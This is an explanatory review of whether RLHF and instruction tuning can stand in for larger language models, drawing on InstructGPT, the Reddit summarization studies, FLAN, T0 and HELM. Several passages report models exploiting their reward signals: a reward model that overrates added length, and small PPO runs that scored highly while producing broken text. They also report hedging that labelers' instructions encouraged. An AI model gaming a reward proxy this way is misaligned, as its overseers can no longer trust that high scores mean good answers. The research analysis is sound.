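# Can RLHF and Instruction Tuning Replace Larger Models? The Evidence from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and After

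## Model size, pretraining and what comes after

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are the pieces that text is split into before the network processes it, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion.

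Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a training program goes through a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model. Everything a developer does to the model after that is post-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with post-training to those of GPT-3 without it. If a little extra training can match the benefit of making a network a hundred times larger, developers could save a lot of money. To judge whether it can, one needs to know what a larger network improves, what it costs, and what the extra training changes.

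### Why a base model may not answer

A base model continues text, so it won't necessarily answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Lists of questions are common on the web, so another question is a good prediction.

Base models often contain the information needed to answer a question, even when they don't answer it cleanly. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

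GPT-3 behaved the same way. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text on a random web page. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 what a list was for in a short computer program, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, and noted that GPT-3 answers it about half the time.

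A base model may give a bad reply because its parameters don't encode what the answer requires or because the prompt didn't elicit it. A larger network mostly helps with the first problem. Users can address the second by putting a few sample questions and answers before the real question (a "few-shot" prompt).

### What size buys and what it costs

Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a test text. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.25 every time would have a loss of 1.39.

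Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a power law in each of three quantities, so long as the other two are not holding it back: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, counted in arithmetic operations. For parameters the law is

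$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way software cuts the text. The exponents for data and compute are about 0.095 and 0.050. These are small numbers. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.70. The return is modest, but it was steady across several orders of magnitude, which is why developers were willing to bet large sums on it.

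Scaling laws are curves fitted to experimental results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, with a floor below which loss does not fall, and warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Loss is also an average over every token of ordinary text, so no fixed rule links a given drop in loss to better arithmetic or to answers that people like more.

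The costs are easier to state. For each token that passes through the network, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing or generating a token takes about $2N$ operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes $6N$ operations per training token, and for a whole run

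$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Kaplan and colleagues leave the parameters that encode the vocabulary and token positions out of $N$. They also drop a term that grows with the length of the text the model is processing, so the estimate gets worse for very long documents. In current models with a "mixture of experts" design, only part of the network works on any given token. Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. The compute formulas should use the smaller figure.

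For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ training operations. Generating one token takes about 350 billion operations, compared with 2.6 billion for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This computation is repeated for every token and every user, so the 135-to-1 ratio accounts for much of the appeal of a small model that does the same job.

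A developer with a fixed budget $C$ has to choose between more parameters and more data, since doubling one halves the other. Kaplan and colleagues favoured parameters: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with

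$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain for an ideal model of the text, the second term is the penalty for a finite network and the last is the penalty for finite training. This fit and two other methods all led to roughly the same advice, which is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger with about 3.2 times the data.

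Much of the disagreement came from Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule for every model. The schedule sets how the adjustments to a model shrink over a training run. A model measured partway through a long run performs worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, so short training runs on less data looked less effective than they are.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla scored clearly higher on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

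| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by $6ND$ | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size, without post-training. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that these were the only two comparable runs at that scale, but the result changed how people think about model size. By Chinchilla's standard, GPT-3 was trained on far too little data for its size, which makes it a weaker baseline than its 175 billion parameters suggest. When a small recent model beats a large older one, the reason may be more pretraining data, so it is worth comparing token counts before crediting tuning.

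Small models have since moved further in this direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the Chinchilla rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. It adds that developers deliberately train some models far past this point, because the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) counts the compute for both training and use. In one example, where a model is expected to handle 200 billion tokens for users, a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on 367 billion tokens reaches the same loss as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train but less to run, for an overall saving of 2.6% that grows with use.

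### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of post-training behind OpenAI's 2022 result. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a three-step recipe, applied it to GPT-3 models of three sizes, and named the results InstructGPT.

InstructGPT's training began with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote the answers they would have wanted to about 13,000 training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on these examples, so that it replies to a question with an answer. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers, and usually only the answer tokens count towards the loss.

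Next came comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so one sitting produces a lot of data. These pairs train a reward model, a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced so that it outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Its loss is

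$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying $\sigma$ to the difference in rewards gives the model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose $y_w$.

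Suppose a contractor prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model gives the contractor's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would adjust them much more strongly. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on their difference.

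The number predicts which answer a contractor would pick, and nothing in this loss measures whether that answer is true. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the last step the SFT model writes its own answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in this case, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps so that no single update moves the model very far. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, following Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*:

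$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the SFT model. If training has made an answer 20 times more likely, the logarithm is about 3.0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to 0.9. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called the "KL penalty". According to Stiennon and colleagues, it discourages the model from collapsing into one type of answer and keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful.

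For InstructGPT proper, the researchers also mixed some ordinary pretraining into the PPO step, because PPO alone had made the model worse on several standard language tests.

All this took little compute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised step of the 175-billion-parameter model and 60 for the reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two steps used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so the pretraining figure matches the $6ND$ estimate above.) These figures exclude the cost of human labour, and Lambert mentions data budgets of \$100,000 to \$1 million as the reason many open projects went without RLHF for a while.

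Two later techniques matter for the comparison with size. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with an automatic check that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Inference-time compute is computation used while answering, on longer reasoning or on several attempts at the same problem. By the $2N$ formula, a 1.3-billion-parameter model can generate about 135 tokens with the compute GPT-3 uses for one.

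### Three meanings of "substitute"

The claim that tuning can replace model size can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The preference claim is that people prefer a tuned small model's answers to an untuned large model's. OpenAI's 2022 result is of this kind. The task claim is that the tuned small model does as well as the large one at a particular job, such as translation or school mathematics. This claim can fail even when the preference claim holds. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that InstructGPT improved greatly in human judges' ratings but little or not at all on various language datasets. The same-tuning claim is that the small model does as well as a large model with the same post-training.

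An invented example shows how the preference claim can hold while the same-tuning claim fails. On a test of 100 questions, a small model's parameters encode enough to answer 50 correctly, and a large model's encode enough to answer 80. Without tuning, each model gives an answer to only 40% of the questions and continues the rest as web text. With tuning, each answers every question as well as its parameters allow.

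| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 correct | 50 correct |
| Large model | 32 correct | 80 correct |

Judges now compare answers in pairs, choosing a correct answer over a wrong or missing one and picking at random when neither is better. If the models' successes are independent, the tuned small model beats the untuned large one 59% of the time but beats the tuned large one only 35% of the time. The small model wins the first comparison because tuning removed a handicap that the large model still had, not because it made the small model as capable as the large one.

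The task claim depends on the task and how it is tested. With a few sample answers in the prompt, the large model might answer every question and score 80 without any tuning, and the small model would lose its lead. On an easier test, where both models encode 95 of the 100 answers, the small model would match the large one even if the large one were tuned too.

The preference claim is true only if tuning improves the small model more than extra size would. In the example, tuning adds 30 points and size adds 12. The same-tuning claim requires much more, because tuning would have to help the small model more than the large one, by enough to close the original gap. Instead, it adds 30 points to the small model and 48 to the large one. Finding out whether real models behave this way requires a test that tunes both models.

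The preference claim is still useful to a developer who has a base model, because it is a reason to tune that model before paying for a bigger one. It is less useful to someone choosing between finished products. According to Lambert, preference tuning has been a minimum requirement for releasing a good model since late 2023, so the larger model will nearly always have had it too.

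## Human preference tests of small tuned models against large ones

Two years before InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used the same method to train models for a narrower task, summarizing posts from the web forum Reddit. The InstructGPT team later adopted their KL penalty. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), so the site has many posts with human-written summaries. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts dealt with relationships.

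All the models began as GPT-3-style base models. Supervised models of up to 13 billion parameters (13B) learned to imitate the users' summaries. Feedback models of 1.3B and 6.7B started with the same training, then went through the reward-model and PPO steps. Labelers compared each model's summary of a post with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summary 61% of the time and the 13B supervised model's 43% of the time.

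Both percentages compare a model's summaries with those written by Reddit users, not with the other model's. The reward model's formula treats the chance of winning as $\sigma$ of a difference in scores, so it gives a rough estimate of how the two models would compare directly. A 61% win rate puts the small feedback model $\ln(0.61/0.39) = 0.45$ above the human summaries, and a 43% win rate puts the large supervised model 0.28 below them. The difference of 0.73 corresponds to the small model winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

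The large model here was a stronger baseline than the untuned GPT-3 in the InstructGPT result, since it had already had supervised fine-tuning for this exact task. But it was trained to imitate summaries by Reddit users, and a perfect imitator would win about half its comparisons with them. The large supervised model already won 43%, so more parameters could improve its score only a little. The feedback models could pass 50% because labelers could prefer a model's summary to the Reddit user's.

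A fairer baseline would have been trained on summaries that paid labelers wrote carefully. Stiennon and colleagues decided this would cost too much. Their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of better human data. This might not matter to a developer, since the two together improved results more than a tenfold increase in size did.

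### Size after feedback

Model size still helped after tuning. The 6.7B feedback model won roughly 70% of its comparisons with the human summaries. By the same conversion, labelers would choose it over the 1.3B feedback model about 60% of the time.

A second experiment shows this more clearly. Stiennon and colleagues had the Reddit-trained models summarize news articles without further training, and asked labelers to rate the summaries' overall quality from 1 to 7.

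| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised on Reddit | 138 | 4.26 |
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 1.3B, feedback on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

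Feedback raised the 1.3B model's rating by 0.60 points and the 6.7B model's by 0.84. When both models had the same tuning, the larger one was rated 0.15 points higher without feedback and 0.39 points higher with it. As in the invented 100-question test in the previous section, feedback lifted the small model past the larger supervised one but also widened the gap between the two sizes. The experiment covers only two sizes and one kind of task.

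The 6.7B model with supervised training on news articles beat both feedback models, which were tuned only on Reddit posts. In this test, training on data from the right domain helped more than human feedback from a different domain. The highest rating went to a summary made without a model, by copying the first three sentences of the article.

### Length as a confound

Those three sentences were about 50% longer than the news sites' highlights. The researchers estimated that, at the highlights' length, the sentences would have scored 5.68 instead of 6.23, so most of their advantage over the highlights came from length.

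Longer summaries get better ratings partly because they can cover more. One Reddit post came from a 20-year-old about to go on a first date. The supervised 6.7B model's summary mentioned the beach and included the question of what to bring. The feedback model's summary included the bike ride, the nerves and the fact that this was a first date. When labelers scored Reddit summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, the feedback models led on all four, with the largest lead on coverage. The labelers' instructions also listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with conciseness fifth.

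To find out how much of the preference was due to length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the labelers' choices:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + b \ln \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of each source of summaries, $\ell$ is the length of each summary, and $b$ measures how strongly length affects the choice. If the two lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and the choice depends only on quality. This correction lowered the feedback models' win rates against the human summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the 6.7B model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at that size.

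Correcting for length matters more in the news experiment. The 1.3B feedback model scored 0.45 points above the 6.7B supervised model, with summaries 39 characters longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that ratings rise by 1.28 points per 100 extra characters for the small feedback model and by 0.38 for the large supervised one. Lengthening the supervised model's summaries to match would raise its score to about 4.56, still 0.30 behind. Shortening the feedback model's summaries instead would lower its score to about 4.36, eliminating its lead. Whether the small model wins on news articles therefore depends on how long one thinks a summary should be.

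Part of the extra length may come from the reward model. When people edited summaries to improve them, the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time if the edit made the summary longer, but only 66% of the time if it made it shorter. Human judges preferred the edited version 89% and 76% of the time, respectively. Training against such a reward model therefore rewards adding words somewhat more than people would.

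### The open reproduction

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the Reddit experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available base models. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, each with four random seeds, and used one learning rate throughout instead of tuning it for each size. GPT-3.5 judged the outputs, so the results are evidence about human preference only to the extent that its choices match people's.

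The gains from RLHF grew with model size. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and both the 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released from the original experiment. Two of the 1B runs failed. Their summaries got high scores from the reward model, but GPT-3.5 chose them less than 20% of the time, and some ran whole sentences together without spaces.

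The small reward models may have been part of the problem. Each policy (the model that writes the answers) was trained against a reward model of its own size. The 1B reward models predicted the human choice in 63% of validation pairs, compared with 67% at 2.8B and 69% at 6.9B. Agreement with GPT-3.5, the final judge, varied more, from close to 40% at 1B to 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B.

Huang and colleagues also found that length mattered. Models trained with PPO beat those with supervised fine-tuning alone at every summary length, so length can't fully explain PPO's advantage, but PPO's win rate rose as summaries got longer. In a side experiment, rescaling the rewards during training produced shorter summaries and a lower win rate. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without rescaling did about equally well, so rescaling lowered the win rate mainly by shortening the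 summaries.

### InstructGPT's preference results

The InstructGPT experiment tested models on whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, rather than on one kind of summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares models with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training set.

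At each model size, labelers saw answers from unmodified GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 after PPO, with and without some pretraining text mixed into the training data. The PPO version with pretraining text is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers scored every model by how often labelers preferred its answers to those of the 175B supervised model, which they chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle.

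Labelers ranked plain GPT-3 last. A good prompt improved it substantially, supervised fine-tuning did better, and PPO did better still. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training made little difference to labelers' preferences. Some of the comparisons were between two 175B models, so they isolate the effect of tuning at a fixed size.

| Rival, 175B | How often labelers preferred 175B InstructGPT |
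|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning | 73% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

The few-shot prompt removed about half of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 without any training. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without the prompt and 71% against GPT-3 with it, which correspond to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 on the scale of the reward model's scores. The prompted model did slightly better against InstructGPT than the supervised model did. The margins of error overlap, so these two results don't overturn the ordering of the two models, but they suggest that the step from a good prompt to supervised fine-tuning was fairly small at 175B.

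FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks that researchers had rephrased as instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the model tuned on 13,000 prompts like those customers wrote. The researchers attribute this to academic collections favouring tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. The results of instruction tuning therefore depend heavily on the tasks used, and a developer who tuned a small model on FLAN and expected InstructGPT's results with customers would probably have been disappointed.

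Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Among the tuned models, win rates still rose with size.

The benefit of size after tuning can be enormous on a particular task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* is a separate study from the same year that tested both families on removing offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives these accuracies, with approximate sizes for the smaller models:

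| | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

Success on this task depended almost entirely on model size, and tuning made almost no difference. The 1.3B InstructGPT model, whose answers people generally preferred to GPT-3's, almost never succeeded, while the untuned 175B model succeeded more than a third of the time. At 175B, the gap between the tuned and untuned models is small enough to be noise.

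### The cost argument

Tuning the 175B model took a total of about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

The smaller versions of GPT-3 were also trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the $6ND$ formula, pretraining a 1.3B model took about 27 petaflop/s-days. Tuning it can't have taken more than the 65 petaflop/s-days used to tune the 175B model. The total is therefore at most 92 petaflop/s-days, or about 2.5% of the compute used to pretrain the 175B GPT-3.

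That total leaves out the reward model, which had 6B parameters. Tuning it took little compute, but pretraining its 6B base model took about 125 petaflop/s-days by the same formula. OpenAI already had that base model. A developer starting from nothing would have to pretrain one, which would raise the total to about 217 petaflop/s-days, or 6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The reward model, which grades the answers, would then account for more of the compute than the model that writes them.

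From these costs and the preference results, OpenAI's researchers concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. They also concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was at that time more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* makes the same claim without that qualifier.

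The conclusion is about how a developer should spend additional money, but the experiment measured only the value of starting to tune an untuned model. GPT-3 had received 3,640 petaflop/s-days of pretraining and no RLHF, so it would be surprising if a little RLHF weren't good value. Once a developer has tuned a model, the choice is between more tuning and a larger model, and a comparison with an untuned model doesn't show which is better. The inference was sound advice for a company with an untuned GPT-3 in early 2022, because tuning was cheap and the prompts that mattered were its customers'.

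### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that the larger model, GPT-3, had no tuning. The few-shot result partly answers this, since it shows that the small model wasn't winning only because GPT-3 failed to recognize a request. But the few-shot prompt was generic. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they kept the one that scored best with the reward model. A user who wrote examples for each task might have got better results from GPT-3, though the comparison would still have been between a tuned model and an untuned one.

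The test prompts may also have favored InstructGPT. Most came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, and people learn to phrase requests in ways their model handles well. OpenAI repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and reported that labelers significantly preferred InstructGPT on both sets. The larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on the GPT-3 prompts, but the overall results barely changed, which is fairly good evidence that the choice of prompts doesn't explain the preference.

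The mix of tasks is a bigger problem. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts and brainstorming another 11.2%, about 57% in total. If someone asks for five ideas for getting enthusiastic about a career again, a small model that understands the request can give a perfectly good answer, and a large model's extra knowledge may make little difference. Questions that the model had to answer from its own knowledge made up 12.4%. The researchers also generally told labelers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This was better than having them guess, but it probably removed some of the hard technical questions on which a larger model would have had the advantage. The researchers concede that the result depends on the tasks when they qualify their claim by referring to their customers' tasks.

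OpenAI used the same 6B reward model for policies of every size, so the 1.3B model learned from the scores of a model more than four times larger. Some of the small model's quality may therefore come from the larger reward model. The Reddit experiment is good evidence that a larger reward model isn't essential, because Stiennon and colleagues matched the sizes of the reward model and the policy, and their 1.3B policy still beat the much larger supervised model. However, the failed runs of Huang and colleagues suggest that training against a 1B reward model is less reliable. Users never run the reward model, so it adds to the cost of building the small model but not to the cost of each answer.

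The labelers who compared the final models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. To check, OpenAI's researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The tastes were evidently not limited to a few individuals. However, both sets of labelers came from the same hiring services, and neither had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

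Even when labelers agree, their preferences can reward style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the example of a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT wrote a long paragraph about the many factors involved and listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned that preference. InstructGPT's answer is clearly better than GPT-3's, but a labeler who prefers it is rewarding caution as well as knowledge.

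The 1.3B InstructGPT model looks weakest on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the PPO models generally gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3 did. The 1.3B model was an exception and did slightly worse than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size, even though tuning had made its answers more appealing.

OpenAI's researchers also measured how often a model invents information in tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains everything it needs. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. That is a large improvement, but both figures are averages over the three model sizes, so they don't show how much the 1.3B model improved. A small model's lack of stored knowledge also matters least in tasks like these.

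## Benchmark tests of tuned models across sizes

The 1.3B InstructGPT model does much worse against GPT-3 on tests where each question has a known answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives scores for GPT-3 and InstructGPT at each size on public benchmarks. Every prompt for the scores below included a few solved examples, so even an untuned model could tell what kind of answer to give. HellaSwag, WSC, RTE and SST scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, also out of 100.

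| Test | Task | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| RTE | Judge whether a conclusion follows | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| SST | Label a review positive or negative | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
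| QuAC | Answer a chain of questions on a text | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| SQuADv2 | Answer from a text, or say it isn't there | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Count and calculate from a text | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| Translation | French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

People preferred the tuned 1.3B model's answers to those of the untuned 175B model, but the tuned model scores lower than both the untuned 6B and 175B GPT-3 models on all eight tests. It still trails the 175B model when the examples are removed from the prompt.

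There are two exceptions. The small tuned model's news summaries overlapped slightly more with reference summaries than those of the untuned 175B GPT-3. Automatic graders also marked 28.5% of its TruthfulQA answers true and informative, against 25.1% for GPT-3, though the human grading reported earlier was less favorable to the small model.

The table also shows that tuning left the advantage of size about the same. Averaged over the eight tests, the 175B model led the 1.3B model by 12.1 points when neither was tuned and 13.8 when both were. Averaging different kinds of score is crude, and the increase comes entirely from RTE, which has only 277 questions. Without RTE, the lead was 13.4 points before tuning and 12.6 after.

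Without examples in the prompt, tuning narrows the average gap between the small and large models from 14.4 points to 10.1. Much of that comes from SST, where tuning raised the small model's score from 59.2 to 81.2. But the untuned small model scores 84.2 when the prompt includes examples, so tuning mostly taught it what a few examples could have shown it. Another part comes from DROP, where the gap narrowed because tuning lowered the large model's score from 27.5 to 15.2.

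### Instruction tuning against untuned GPT-3

OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT on customers' requests, but small models do better on benchmarks when developers tune them on tasks that resemble benchmarks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues started with LaMDA-PT, a 137B base model from Google, and 62 public datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 kinds of task, such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its items into instructions. For example, two templates might ask in different words whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They called the tuned model FLAN.

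*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* tested FLAN on one kind of task at a time, after tuning it only on the other kinds. With no examples in the prompt (a "zero-shot" test), FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It won on only ten when GPT-3 was given examples, so half of its wins depended on GPT-3 having only the instruction.

The comparison between FLAN and GPT-3 provides little evidence about the effect of size, because 137B parameters isn't much smaller than 175B and the models weren't tuned the same way. Their pretraining data also differed. LaMDA-PT's pretraining collection held 2.49 trillion tokens, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT, its base model, better isolates the effect of tuning. Wei and colleagues found that tuning improved zero-shot scores on most datasets after only about 250 million tokens of extra training. But FLAN beat LaMDA-PT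 on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks. Many of these tasks involve finishing a sentence, which pretraining already teaches.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) tested a much larger difference in size. It introduced T0, an 11B version of Google's T5 model tuned on a similar mixture, with four kinds of task kept out of training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of the 11 datasets for those tasks. Before tuning, the T5 model had not beaten GPT-3 on the datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but after tuning it beat GPT-3 on all of them.

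This is evidence that a tuned small model can equal a large one on particular tasks, but it doesn't compare models with the same tuning either, because GPT-3 was untuned and was given no examples. Under those conditions, GPT-3's accuracy depended on how the question was worded. Sanh and colleagues ran it on RTE with ten wordings. The one from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave 58.8% accuracy, and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to guessing on a yes-or-no test. Part of T0's advantage was that it handled wordings on which GPT-3 did poorly.

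T0 is also sensitive to wording. Its median accuracy on HellaSwag was only 34%. When the researchers deleted the instructions and simply let the model complete the passage, accuracy rose to 58%, so the instructions had kept it from performing as well as it could.

### Giving the large models examples

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gave the untuned models a fairer test. It ran 30 models from 12 organizations on the same tests, with five solved examples in each prompt. Before this, some prominent models had no test in common.

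The most accurate model was text-davinci-002, a tuned model from OpenAI. An untuned 530B model from Microsoft and Nvidia came second, and a tuned 52B model from Anthropic came third. The order was the same on fairness, measured here as accuracy when the wording changes, for example to another dialect. On both measures, the 52B model came close to the 530B model at a tenth of the size. It also finished ahead of the untuned models in the 175B range, including GPT-3 and Meta's OPT.

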